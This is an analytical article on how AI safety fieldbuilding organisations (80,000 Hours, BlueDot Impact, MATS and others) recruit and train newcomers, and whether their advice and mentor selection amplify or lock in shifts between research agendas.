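# How career advice and training programmes amplify changes of strategy in AI safety

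## The organisations that bring people into AI safety

AI safety is a young field of research and policy work that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In 2017 a few dozen people worked on it full-time, and by 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Some of that growth followed the general surge of interest in AI, and some came from organisations that recruit and train people for the field, which is known as fieldbuilding. In a survey of several hundred people in the field by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, over 60% named a particular fieldbuilding project among the main influences on their choice of path. The survey reached only people who had ended up in the field, and 80,000 Hours, which reports the figure, does fieldbuilding itself. But even a much lower figure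 would mean that a handful of organisations affect who joins and what they work on.

That influence matters most during a field pivot, when many people in AI safety come to think, within a year or two, that a different line of research or a different kind of work is the most valuable. Newcomers have no projects to abandon, so they might move further towards the new work than established researchers would. But they might also keep doing what the people they learned from favoured at the time, even after opinion has changed again.

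### From a podcast to a job

A software engineer might first hear the case for working on AI risk on the 80,000 Hours podcast. 80,000 Hours (2026) also publishes guides and videos, runs a job board, introduces candidates to employers and advises people one to one. It has concentrated on AI since 2025, when it argued in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive within a decade. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

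The engineer might next take a course from BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. Most people start with *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 to 40 hours. BlueDot advertises it as a way to decide which problems matter most and whether to aim for technical research, governance, biosecurity or a new project. Newcomers therefore start choosing between kinds of work well before they meet a research supervisor. A second course, *Technical AI Safety*, leads to an optional project sprint with an expert, in which many participants produce their first piece of safety research. At about this point the engineer might also book a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser.

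Two other programmes can prepare someone for full-time research. ARENA is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches engineers the technical skills for alignment work, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. SPAR is a part-time, remote programme in which participants work on a project under a research mentor.

The next step is a full-time fellowship. The best known is MATS, which pairs participants with established researchers in Berkeley and London. Its terms are used throughout this subject. A mentor is a researcher who supervises participants, who are called fellows (formerly "scholars"). A stream is a mentor or group of mentors, together with their fellows and projects, and has its own research agenda. A cohort is the group of fellows who go through the programme together. The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows who do well can apply for an extension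 of 6 to 12 months, with funding and continued mentorship for their research. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied.

How much choice fellows have depends on the stream. In one stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. In the "megastream", which pools mentors from several organisations, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start of the programme. Fellows try some out for about a week and then state their preferences. In both streams, fellows choose within what mentors want to work on, so a change of strategy can most directly enter the programme through the choice of mentors.

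After an extension, the engineer might take a job at Anthropic, Redwood Research or the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to the organisations' own figures, 75% of the people who took part in MATS before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and 25% of graduates from BlueDot, which comes much earlier on the route, find "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course.

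Many people skip steps, since MATS does not require previous experience in AI safety. Others take a parallel route, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays people to do several months of safety research with mentors from the company. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a three-month fellowship for people heading towards policy and governance. It took a record 74 people in 2025, with cohorts in Washington and London. The organisations also share staff. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* describes a fieldbuilding stream mentored by BlueDot's chief executive.

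Most of these programmes have been active in the past few months. MATS (2026) is moving to three cohorts a year. It scheduled its first autumn cohort for 28 September to 4 December, and the next begins on 19 January 2027. BlueDot took applications for four courses in November. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists ARENA's latest round as ending on 6 November and GovAI's applications for summer 2027 as closing on 22 November. It also cites a May 2026 guide that gave the Anthropic programme's acceptance rate as about 1.6%, from more than 2,000 applications. 80,000 Hours was still sending would-be researchers to SPAR in spring 2026.

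### The main agendas

An agenda is a line of research with its own problem, methods and leading researchers. Six of them come up repeatedly:

- **Interpretability** explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings, for instance to detect deception.
- **Evaluations** measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave, such as whether it could carry out a cyberattack.
- **Scalable oversight** looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided.
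- **Control** designs monitoring and restrictions that should prevent serious harm even if a model is working against its overseers.
- **Agent foundations** uses mathematics and philosophy to ask what it is for a system to have goals, and when people could justifiably trust one.
- **Governance** covers the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that determine how people build and use AI.

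The boundaries between research agendas are loose. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher whose MATS stream is among the largest, now describes a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability that includes reading a model's written reasoning as well as examining its internals. A fellow in that stream could spend the summer on work that another mentor would classify as control or evaluations. This makes it hard to track a pivot by counting people, because an agenda can keep its name and headcount while its members change what they do.

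### The programmes beside the field

MATS first wrote about its own influence on the field after its winter 2023-24 cohort of 63 fellows. In Drew, Vaughan, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024), *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, its staff compared a programme of about 60 people with a field of about 500 technical researchers, which makes one cohort equal to about 12% of the technical field. They warned that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer" the field's composition.

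*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of the field's size, with a figure for the full-time equivalent staff of each organisation it lists. The newest estimate is much rougher. In an interview that BlueDot Impact published on 20 October 2026, Erwan spoke of "something like two to three thousand people working full time" on making AI go well.

| Date | Estimate | Whom it covers | Source |
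|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A few dozen | Everyone working full-time on AI risk | 80,000 Hours |
| 2022 | About 400 | 300 technical, 100 non-technical | McAleese |
| Early 2024 | About 500 | Technical researchers only | Drew and colleagues |
| September 2025 | About 1,100 | 600 technical, 500 non-technical | McAleese |
| October 2026 | 2,000 to 3,000 | Everyone working full-time to make AI go well | BlueDot Impact |

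Much of the apparent doubling of the field between the last two rows probably comes from whom each estimate includes. McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff would give about 750 of them by autumn 2026. Readers also objected that the 2025 count left out academics and others who do safety work at organisations without a safety label, and McAleese largely agreed.

For summer 2026 MATS planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort to that date. The 120 fellows are equivalent to 4 to 6% of Erwan's estimate for the whole field, or 16% of the 750 technical people, though some of them work on governance or fieldbuilding. MATS has roughly doubled its cohort since early 2024 without clearly becoming a larger part of the field, but the number of programmes around it has grown. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes, estimate that about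 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and about 300 will do fellowships for other kinds of work. Someone who does SPAR and then MATS may be counted twice, and many fellows will not stay in the field. Even so, the number of research trainees in that one year is close to the low end of Erwan's estimate. With so many newcomers, how they divide among agendas could quickly change the field's mix of work.

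### Amplification and lock-in

Newcomers amplify a change of strategy when they shift the field's mix of work further or faster than established researchers would by changing their own work. Suppose that in a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 (20%) work on evaluations. Opinion turns towards evaluations, and over the next year 50 established researchers switch to them, raising the share to 25%. In the same year, 300 newcomers join the field. If half of them work on evaluations, the share rises to 31% (400 of 1,300), so the newcomers have amplified the change. If a quarter do, the share stays at 25% and they have not amplified it. If only 15% do, perhaps because they trained under mentors chosen before opinion turned, the share is 23% and they have slowed the change.

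In general, the extra movement is *w*(*n* − *e*), where *w* is the newcomers' fraction of the enlarged field, *n* is the fraction of newcomers in the agenda and *e* is the fraction of established researchers in it after they have made their own moves. Newcomers amplify a pivot only if *n* is higher than *e* when the pivot is towards the agenda, or lower than *e* when the pivot is away from it. This test has a weakness, because *e* may depend on the intake. Established researchers might stay where they are because newcomers are already filling the gap, or switch because capable fellows want to work on the new topic.

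Lock-in means that an agenda keeps its share of people after the reasons for that share have weakened, because of how programmes selected and trained them. Anyone who claims lock-in has to say when the reasons weakened and support this with evidence other than headcount, such as disappointing results or leading researchers publicly lowering their expectations. The share then has to last longer than people need to finish the projects they already had under way. If training contributes to lock-in, people who trained in the agenda should also leave it less readily than comparable researchers who came in another way. If they leave just as readily, and the share lasts because employers keep hiring for that work, lock-in in this sense is not the explanation.

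An agenda's share of the field does not establish any of this. In winter 2023-24, 44% of MATS fellows' research was on interpretability, compared with 18% on evaluations and demonstrations and 17% on oversight and control. MATS staff, answering readers of the retrospective, said that interpretability also attracted the most interest from prospective mentors and applicants. A reader who works on AI policy replied that MATS strongly influences its fellows' interests because it selects both mentors and fellows. That is partly right, but the applicants had stated their interests before MATS chose among them, although people drawn to governance may have applied elsewhere. Wherever the interest came from, an agenda could have a large share at one date simply because many people judged the work promising. An agenda with only a tenth of the field could be locked in if people kept working on it after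 the case for it no longer held.

The 44% is more directly relevant to amplification, but it needs a comparison there too. In McAleese's list, 122 of about 620 active technical staff, roughly a fifth, are classed under interpretability. Compared with that, the MATS intake would look heavily tilted towards interpretability. But the list dates from a year and a half later and gives each organisation a single label. All 40 people listed at Anthropic are therefore classed under interpretability, although the company does other safety research, and all 30 at Google DeepMind, where Nanda works, are classed under "miscellaneous".

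## How 80,000 Hours narrowed its advice in 2025, and how far its advice moves people

In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours announced a new strategy and began putting most of its new work into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had already ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but until 2025 its staff had also researched careers in fields such as global health, animal welfare and nuclear security.

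80,000 Hours gave three reasons. AGI could plausibly arrive soon, much earlier than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms that would apply to it, so people who moved quickly could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours believed it could help many more people do so.

The original announcement cited an aggregate forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, an analysis of the limits to AI scaling and the views of people inside AI companies as evidence on timing. One reader objected that an AI could satisfy the Metaculus question by passing a few tests and assembling a model car, without being able to do an office worker's job. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy" and said the staff had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved.

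The change was greatest for articles and the podcast. Writers would produce nothing new on topics unrelated to AGI "for the foreseeable future", although the old articles stayed online. By 80,000 Hours' count, about 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 were about AI, and the team planned to raise that share to 80% over the next two years. The job board still listed jobs outside AI, but its staff spent less time looking for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and displayed the most promising AI jobs more prominently.

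Advisers had less to change, because they already gave priority to people interested in AI. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that advisers began to approach people who could contribute to AI safety soon. They also became more selective, which cut the number of calls by about a fifth. In 2023, after a pause of more than two years, 80,000 Hours had restarted headhunting, in which staff send employers lists of possible candidates. It did so partly because staff had come to think transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. In 2025 the team used language models to cut the human work in a search from 2–5 hours to as little as 5 minutes.

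80,000 Hours moved its effort from other causes to AI, not between kinds of AI safety work, so the change was not in itself a pivot within the field. It should most directly affect how many people enter the field. Which agendas they work on depends on which AI careers the organisation recommends and on the programmes that train them afterwards.

### How it would notice a mistake

80,000 Hours wrote that it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing the new strategy. It also promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong, so that it could react quickly. It might reconsider, for example, if it got new information about the likely course of AI or about how much it could achieve with this strategy. Both examples are broad, and neither includes a number or a date at which staff would reconsider.

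The organisation's later public documents do not include one. The September 2025 review deliberately left out future plans, so the omission there means little. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours wrote that its work would change if it no longer thought that making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem. Only the staff can tell whether that condition holds. They may have a more specific, unpublished list.

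80,000 Hours has changed course when it had results to measure. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships. After an internal analysis suggested that the adverts were too expensive a way of finding its most promising users, it planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. It had paused headhunting in 2021, partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. Comparing AI with other causes is much harder, because nobody can yet observe how far careers in AI safety have reduced the risk.

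Within a year of adopting the strategy, 80,000 Hours moved its AGI forecast later but kept the strategy the same. The announcement on its website referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026, and 80,000 Hours then changed this to "AGI within the next decade". It explained in a footnote that it still considered AGI by 2030 plausible but now thought 2030 to 2035 more likely, and gave neither period a probability above 50%.

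Whether this was robustness or inertia depends on how much the original decision relied on the earlier date. The choice of AI over other causes probably did not rely on it, because AGI in 2033 would still arrive early in a current student's career and leave little time to prepare laws and institutions. Other choices depended more on urgency. Staff had resisted creating a separate organisation for AI partly because it would take too long. A few more years would also make a doctorate or other slow preparation more worthwhile. A robust approach would be to keep the focus on AI but revise choices like these, and the footnote mentions no such revision.

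During 2025 the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. In late January 2026 Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, which explained why people had come to expect AGI later. Within weeks 80,000 Hours added an update headed "AGI timelines are suddenly very short again". In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called the January episode possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

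Wiblin's timelines had shortened by about a year by July, when he recorded the second episode. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he found it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, though he still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. These are one host's estimates, and they concern the automation of AI research rather than AGI. In its May 2026 strategy, the organisation says only that AI able to do most economically valuable cognitive work is likely by 2040 and could come much sooner, and it notes that this is deliberately conservative and not its current forecast.

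The argument for urgency was therefore weaker for a few months at most, so keeping the strategy during that time does not show inertia. Several years of lengthening forecasts would be a better test.

That test would be easier to apply if 80,000 Hours publicly committed to reversing the strategy under named conditions. One reader of the announcement hoped that the organisation would turn back after a year or two. Staff promised to watch their results, any unexpected harm and whether AI developed as they expected, but set no conditions for reversing. But a rule tied to the Metaculus forecast might have triggered a retreat in January 2026, just before expected timelines shortened again. The organisation could avoid this by requiring a change to last, for example through two successive annual reviews. Staff could keep the right to override the rule, provided they publicly explained why.

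### Objections to the narrower focus

80,000 Hours announced the change on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Several members thought it was risking a reputation that had taken more than a decade to build. If AI levelled off at impressive but unrevolutionary abilities, the organisation's advice might lose credibility for years. Arden Koehler, who led the website team, accepted the risk. She said that staff would be open about the uncertainty, and that slow AI progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world. Another reader noted that 80,000 Hours would also gain credit if it turned out to be right. But a mistake would harm some of its readers too, because they would have changed careers on its advice.

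Other critics wanted a separate brand for AI, while the existing one kept covering every cause. People looking for general advice on doing good already knew the 80,000 Hours name, and smaller organisations could not quickly replace it. Staff had considered a second website and did not rule it out. Koehler leaned towards changing the existing site, because a new one would need time to find an audience. She also thought readers needed to know that AGI might be close, and that the old site failed to convey this.

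One commenter argued that at least one organisation should advise on all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. Another replied that some organisation also had to give expert advice on AI careers immediately, and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours had the staff to do it. If both were right, whether 80,000 Hours should have narrowed its advice depends on which gap another organisation could fill sooner. Probably Good, a smaller organisation, already offered careers advice on a range of causes, which favours narrowing, but it did not have a comparable audience.

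Neglecting other causes could also reduce the number of people who reach AI safety. A French fundraiser wrote that he had found effective altruism through the site's general careers advice and would have skipped a site about AI. He later came to see existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) as a top priority, and gave much of his money to AI work. An organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending students to 80,000 Hours for advice. Koehler conceded that the audience might shrink, but hoped to reach older people and those who respond to urgency. Another commenter thought it more honest to tell students where the advice was likely to lead.

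80,000 Hours' total audience has grown so far. By September 2025, people had already spent more than twice as many hours on its content that year as in all of 2024. Most of the increase came from video, including a film about the *AI 2027* scenario that had 5.1 million views. This growth eases concerns about reach more than concerns about who enters the field. The organisation suspects that its YouTube audience may be less engaged than its audience elsewhere, and the figures don't show students who would have come for advice on global health but now stay away.

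In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, BiologyTranslated (2025), a student organiser, objected to how the organisation had made the change. The organiser had received no warning and wanted other groups to have time to fill the gap. A commenter replied that the announcement only made explicit what had long been true, and that young people could now make better decisions. The post also listed other organisations that had recently changed direction, including BlueDot, which had moved from biosecurity towards AI. If several organisations make the same bet, newcomers get the same advice at each step, and it may look more independently confirmed than it is.

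Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, saw no credible way to build AGI safely and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for a halt to development. He thought it had done harm by encouraging people to join AI companies. Koehler replied that the new strategy allowed for research into how a pause could work, but that she was less pessimistic than Miller about safety and more pessimistic about getting the whole world to stop. By July 2026 Wiblin, who had declined to sign a well-known call for a pause in 2023, thought the benefits of slowing down were close to outweighing the drawbacks. Opinion inside the organisation about what to do about AI can therefore change while its focus on AI stays fixed. Such changes of opinion more directly affect how newcomers divide among agendas.

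### How many people the advice moves

The 2025 review gives the fullest account of how many people 80,000 Hours reaches.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Podcast listening hours | 129,000 | 275,000 | 375,000 |
| Applications for advising | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Clicks on job vacancies | 147,000 | 432,000 | 962,000 |

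Applications for advising rose tenfold between 2020 and 2024, but calls rose less than fivefold, so the number of calls per 100 applications fell from about 31 to 14. People who had a call in 2024 rated its usefulness at 6.03 out of 7 on average, but the rating doesn't show whether the call changed what they did.

Placements measure how far the advice moves people more directly than clicks do. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found an opportunity through its job board in 2024. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, because many people never report back. Even at that number, there would be about 2,300 clicks for each placement. The count covers every cause on the board and includes volunteer projects and fellowships as well as jobs. MATS is one of those fellowships, so some of the people counted are just starting their training.

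80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports about 181 more placements, identified through a later survey of 91 employers. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, people from the job board made up 20.8% of the top candidates. That is a large share for one website, but many of these candidates might have found the same vacancy on the employer's own site or through a friend.

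80,000 Hours tries to estimate what would have happened without its headhunting. It counts a success when an employer hires someone whom it was not otherwise considering and who had not applied by another route. Between 2023 and September 2025, staff carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. More than half of the searches took place in 2025, so some had not yet had time to produce a hire.

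This is a stricter test than asking people what influenced them, but it doesn't show whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, or whether the person hired would otherwise have taken another job in AI safety. In an August 2026 job advert, 80,000 Hours wrote that roughly half of the people hired for roles it had searched for were never in its database. Its lists of candidates cannot have led to those hires.

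Surveys suggest a much larger influence. In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% named it, second only to personal connections. However, the movement works on many causes. The Coefficient Giving survey is closer to AI safety, but it covers many fieldbuilding projects at once.

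Both surveys reached only people who joined, not those who read the same advice and did something else. Respondents can name several influences, so more than one organisation can claim the same person. Respondents may also remember a podcast more easily than a gradual change of mind. Suppose that 100 people enter the field and 60 of them call 80,000 Hours important. The survey answers would be the same whether 45 of those 60 would have entered anyway, in which case the organisation added 15 people, or only ten would have, in which case it added 50.

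Self-reports can also understate influence. Someone might enter the field because of a friend who listens to the podcast, but name only the friend. The organisation's May 2026 strategy includes language models in its target audience because they pass on information to the people it wants to reach. A student who gets its advice through a chatbot may never know where it came from.

The advising team could get a better estimate because it turns away far more people than it speaks to. It could rank applicants as usual, choose at random among those close to the cut-off, and compare what the chosen and unchosen borderline applicants were doing two years later. The result would apply only to advising borderline applicants, but it would not depend on anyone's memory.

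On current evidence, 80,000 Hours directly places a modest number of people and probably influences many more. Its published figures do not break those people down by agenda, so they cannot show whether it amplifies a change of strategy in the field. The figures are also getting old. The organisation now publishes updates every six months, but in September 2026 its *Organisational reviews* page still listed nothing later than the second half of 2025.

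### Whether the advice encourages too many people

More influence is good only if the people who act on the advice are useful to the field. MacKinlay (2025) argued in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* that nobody has the data to know whether they are. The argument concerns career changers, mainly those with an established career to give up.

Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity. She has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. Let *S* be how much more a year in the new job would be worth than a year in her present one, in dollars, counting both her pay and the good she does. If she discounts the future at rate *d*, getting the job is worth *S*/*d*. She applies for *r* jobs a year, has a probability *p* of success each time, and loses *c* a year while she searches. Searching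 is worthwhile if *rpS*/*d* is greater than *c*, that is, if *p* is greater than *cd*/(*rS*).

Suppose that Alice loses $50,000 a year while searching, makes 24 applications a year and has a discount rate of one third. If the new job is worth $20,000 a year more to her, she breaks even when each application has a 3.5% chance of success. Twelve applications over six months would then give her about a 34% chance of a job, so it can be rational for her to attempt a change that will probably fail. If each application instead had the 1.6% acceptance rate of the Anthropic Fellows Program, her chance would be about 18% and the search would not be worth its cost.

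So far the calculation credits Alice with all the good she would do in the job. But if she had not applied, the employer would have hired someone else, so her real contribution is the difference between her work and that person's. For the field, one more applicant is worth having only if the expected improvement in who gets hired outweighs the loss when an attempt fails. In MacKinlay's model, that loss is the money that applicants like Alice stop giving to charity while they search.

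The result depends on how much applicants differ. MacKinlay first assumes that their impact follows an exponential distribution, in which the best are better than average but not dramatically so. With *K* jobs, *N* applicants and an average impact of *m*, one more applicant then adds about *mK*/*N*. Suppose there are 100 jobs, 1,000 applicants and an average impact worth $50,000 a year. The next applicant has a 10% chance of being hired and, if hired, improves on the person displaced by $50,000 on average, so the expected gain is $5,000. MacKinlay estimates that further applicants do more harm than good once this gain falls below $18,000. In this example that would happen at about 280 applicants, and the other 720 would be a net loss.

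The answer changes if a very few people would achieve vastly more than everyone else. A wide search then makes sense, because finding one of them makes up for many failures. Applicants also learn more about themselves from success, since someone hired from a huge pool is more likely to be one of the exceptional few. But even here too many people apply. Each further application costs Alice the equivalent of only about $690, far below the $18,000 at which it would be best for the field if people stopped. In one version of the model, the best number of applicants is about 11,600, but individuals have reason to keep entering until there are more than 178,000.

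Those totals are not estimates for the real field. The $18,000 comes from Alice's donations, and an applicant who gives nothing to charity would cost the field much less by failing. The model also fixes the number of jobs. Over several years, strong applicants might create more jobs by starting organisations or attracting funding, although a shortage of mentors would still limit how many people could train at once. MacKinlay's assumption that employers can see exactly how good each applicant is works in the opposite direction, because a larger pool brings smaller benefits if employers make mistakes.

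The more durable part of the argument is about incentives and missing information. Organisations that give careers advice do not suffer when applicants fail, so they have a reason to encourage applications even when most will be unsuccessful. Applicants do not know how many others are applying or how good those others are. MacKinlay concludes that nothing in the system would reveal it if the advice were doing harm, but does not claim that it is doing harm now. The post recommends that people like Alice apply for a few jobs before they resign, and treat rejection for a career-transition grant as a reason to stay where they are. Alice would do more good by continuing to donate unless she has strong evidence that she is exceptional.

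80,000 Hours' conduct only partly fits this account. It cut its advertising because the ads attracted too few promising people, and it made advising harder to get. An organisation that simply wanted as many applicants as possible would have done neither. But 80,000 Hours' survey of employers found that weaker candidates from the job board were more common than in 2024, and that a fifth of the top candidates also came from the board. A wide search seems to be producing both strong applicants and wasted applications, and the published figures do not show which effect is larger. To find out, the organisation would also have to follow people who acted on its advice and did not find a job.

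### The advice in 2026

The organisation sets out its current advice mainly in *80,000 Hours*, a book by its co-founder Benjamin Todd. Penguin, the publisher, bills it as an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller. The book updates a careers guide first published more than a decade ago and adds two chapters on AI, one about the job market and one about why AI is the most pressing problem.

Todd plans around three scenarios, which run from AGI by 2029 to a plateau in AI progress that lasts for decades, and he does not think everyone needs to bet on the earliest. If every newcomer prepared for AGI by 2029, few would begin training that takes five years, and the field would be short of those skills if AGI came later. An experienced official who could move into AI policy this year is well placed for the early scenario, while a first-year student may have more to offer in a later one. In SuperDataScience's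 *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast interview, Todd also advised people to keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI cannot yet clear. People who followed that advice would change their work repeatedly, which would make lock-in less likely.

In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine careers focused on AI:

- governance and policy
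- technical safety research
- fieldbuilding
- security
- hardware
- work on AI safety and governance related to China
- macrostrategy, or research into the largest questions about how the transition to advanced AI might go
- advocacy
- grantmaking

Its other top paths included journalism, founding organisations, biosecurity and US electoral politics. This is a wide range for an organisation that has narrowed its focus to one problem. A newcomer who doubts that technical research will be enough can still find a path there, including in the kind of advocacy Miller wanted more of.

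The site has also added a free AI careers adviser that anyone can use immediately, so the size of a small team of human advisers no longer limits the number of conversations. If 80,000 Hours changed its recommendations, it could presumably update the AI adviser for every user at once. That would make the advice quicker to correct, but it could also send many people in the same direction before anyone knew whether the change was right.

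The list of careers puts all the technical agendas, from interpretability to agent foundations, under the single heading of technical safety research. A newcomer who chooses that path still has to pick an agenda from those that mentors are offering that year.

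## How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows and decides how many fellows each mentor can take, so it has largely divided the places among agendas before it accepts any applicants. If 1,000 people apply to work on interpretability and 100 apply to work on governance, the interpretability applicants face more competition but get no extra places. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, some mentors in that cohort accepted a third of their applicants and others accepted fewer than 3%.

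Applicants can still choose among the available mentors. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant for the summer 2024 cohort describes interviewing with 12 of the cohort's 40 mentors and getting offers from five.

MATS calls its selection method a "chain of trust". Staff choose expert advisors, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. Staff have a say at every stage, but they cannot be experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on people who know more about each decision. If the advisors change their minds about which agendas matter, a whole cohort may work on different problems, even if applicants' interests have stayed the same.

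### From personal contacts to six questions

In early 2022, Ryan Kidd, now MATS's co-executive director, chose the mentors for its second cohort himself. In February 2026 he told Jacob Haimes, host of the *Into AI Safety* podcast, that he had mostly picked researchers whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at the office where he worked. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which then ran the programme, named six mentors in its call for applications (SERI, 2022).

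That cohort had about 30 participants. When MATS got funding for 60, Kidd began to think his method was a "very arbitrary" way to determine the future of AI safety. He worried about founder effects, in which the research directions that a field emphasises early keep their advantage later.

By winter 2023-24, would-be mentors filled in a form and MATS's executives compared them using six questions, which the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* calls heuristics:

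1. How much would extra work on this agenda reduce catastrophic risk?
2. What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much "exploration value" does the agenda have? For instance, could it lead to a new paradigm if the field needed one?
4. How much experience does the person have in research and mentoring?
5. What would the person do without MATS's support?
6. How would supporting this person and their fellows affect ideas and talent across the field?

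Expert opinion tends to favour what the field already finds promising, while exploration value can favour an agenda that most experts doubt. MATS's warning that it "might unintentionally steer" the field came from the last question. MATS published no weights for the six answers, so its executives had to judge how far to follow expert opinion and how far to hedge against it.

The executives also recognised that a mentor's value depends on who else is in the cohort. They wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that would still be useful if some agendas failed. Similarly, they might give an experienced mentor four fellows before giving a new mentor one, but they might also give the new mentor a first fellow before giving the experienced mentor an eighth. Sixteen of the 23 mentors that winter had not mentored for MATS before.

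MATS planned one cohort at a time, and preferred spending money on an extra fellow in the current cohort to saving it for a later one. This lets each cohort follow the latest opinion, but it leaves no money in reserve for an agenda that starts to look promising a year later.

### Winter 2024-25, step by step

For winter 2024-25, MATS gave outside advisors much of the work of judging mentors. The 87 researchers who applied to be mentors asked for about 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have 80 places.

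Staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30. The 12 who were available formed the panel. They came from research non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers, and most worked in more than one field. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, five on evaluations, five on governance or security, three on scalable oversight and only one on agent foundations.

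The advisors concentrated on applicants in their own areas. They rated each one from 1 to 10, suggested a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, and recorded how confident they were and whether they had a conflict of interest. The median applicant received four ratings, and all but one, who applied late, received at least three.

Staff then averaged the ratings, taking confidence and conflicts into account. As a rule of thumb, they accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more. They also accepted some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the cohort's research more varied, partly because they suspected that their panel was biased. For neglected areas, they paid special attention to specialists' ratings. They set the cut-offs partly to fill 80 places, so 7 was not a fixed standard of quality. With more money, they could have set that cut-off lower.

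Staff divided the places using the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from previous fellows and MATS's research managers. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so staff gave the spare places to other mentors and accepted more from the waiting list. They also made room for one latecomer who was very prominent in the field. The final cohort had 77 fellows.

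| Track | Applicants | Mentors accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 (23%) |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 (10%) |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 (13%) |

The agency track covered agent foundations and related work, such as how AI agents might cooperate.

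Governance's share fell mostly when staff divided the places among mentors. Governance accounted for 17% of applicants and 16% of accepted mentors, but only 10% of fellows, because its mentors took an average of 1.3 fellows each, against 2.2 in oversight and control. Governance mentors may have wanted fewer fellows.

MATS had earlier struggled to find governance mentors. In a reply to readers of the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Kidd wrote that staff had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023 and only one was interested. For the two cohorts after winter 2023-24, they approached 25 and heard back from seven who might mentor. In one of those cohorts, winter 2024-25, MATS turned down nine of its 15 governance applicants. By then the ratings and the number of places limited governance mentorship more than a lack of volunteers did.

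### How average ratings treat minority agendas

An invented example shows how the advisors' opinions could affect the mix of mentors. Suppose MATS has room for 15 mentors and 30 equally good researchers apply, ten each from evaluations, control and agent foundations. Ten advisors each rate every applicant. Six think evaluations is the most valuable agenda, three prefer control and one prefers agent foundations. Each advisor gives 9 to applicants in the agenda they prefer and 5 to the rest.

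If *s* is the fraction of advisors who prefer an agenda, its applicants' average rating is 9*s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 + 4*s*. The average is 7.4 for applicants in evaluations, 6.2 for those in control and 5.4 for those in agent foundations. The applicants are equally good, so these differences come entirely from the advisors' views about agendas.

All ten evaluations applicants pass the cut-off of 7. If MATS filled the other five places strictly by rating, all five would go to control applicants. The cohort would then be 67% evaluations and 33% control, which is close to the advisors' split of 60%, 30% and 10%, but without any agent foundations. The diversity band lets staff instead accept, say, three mentors from control and two from agent foundations.

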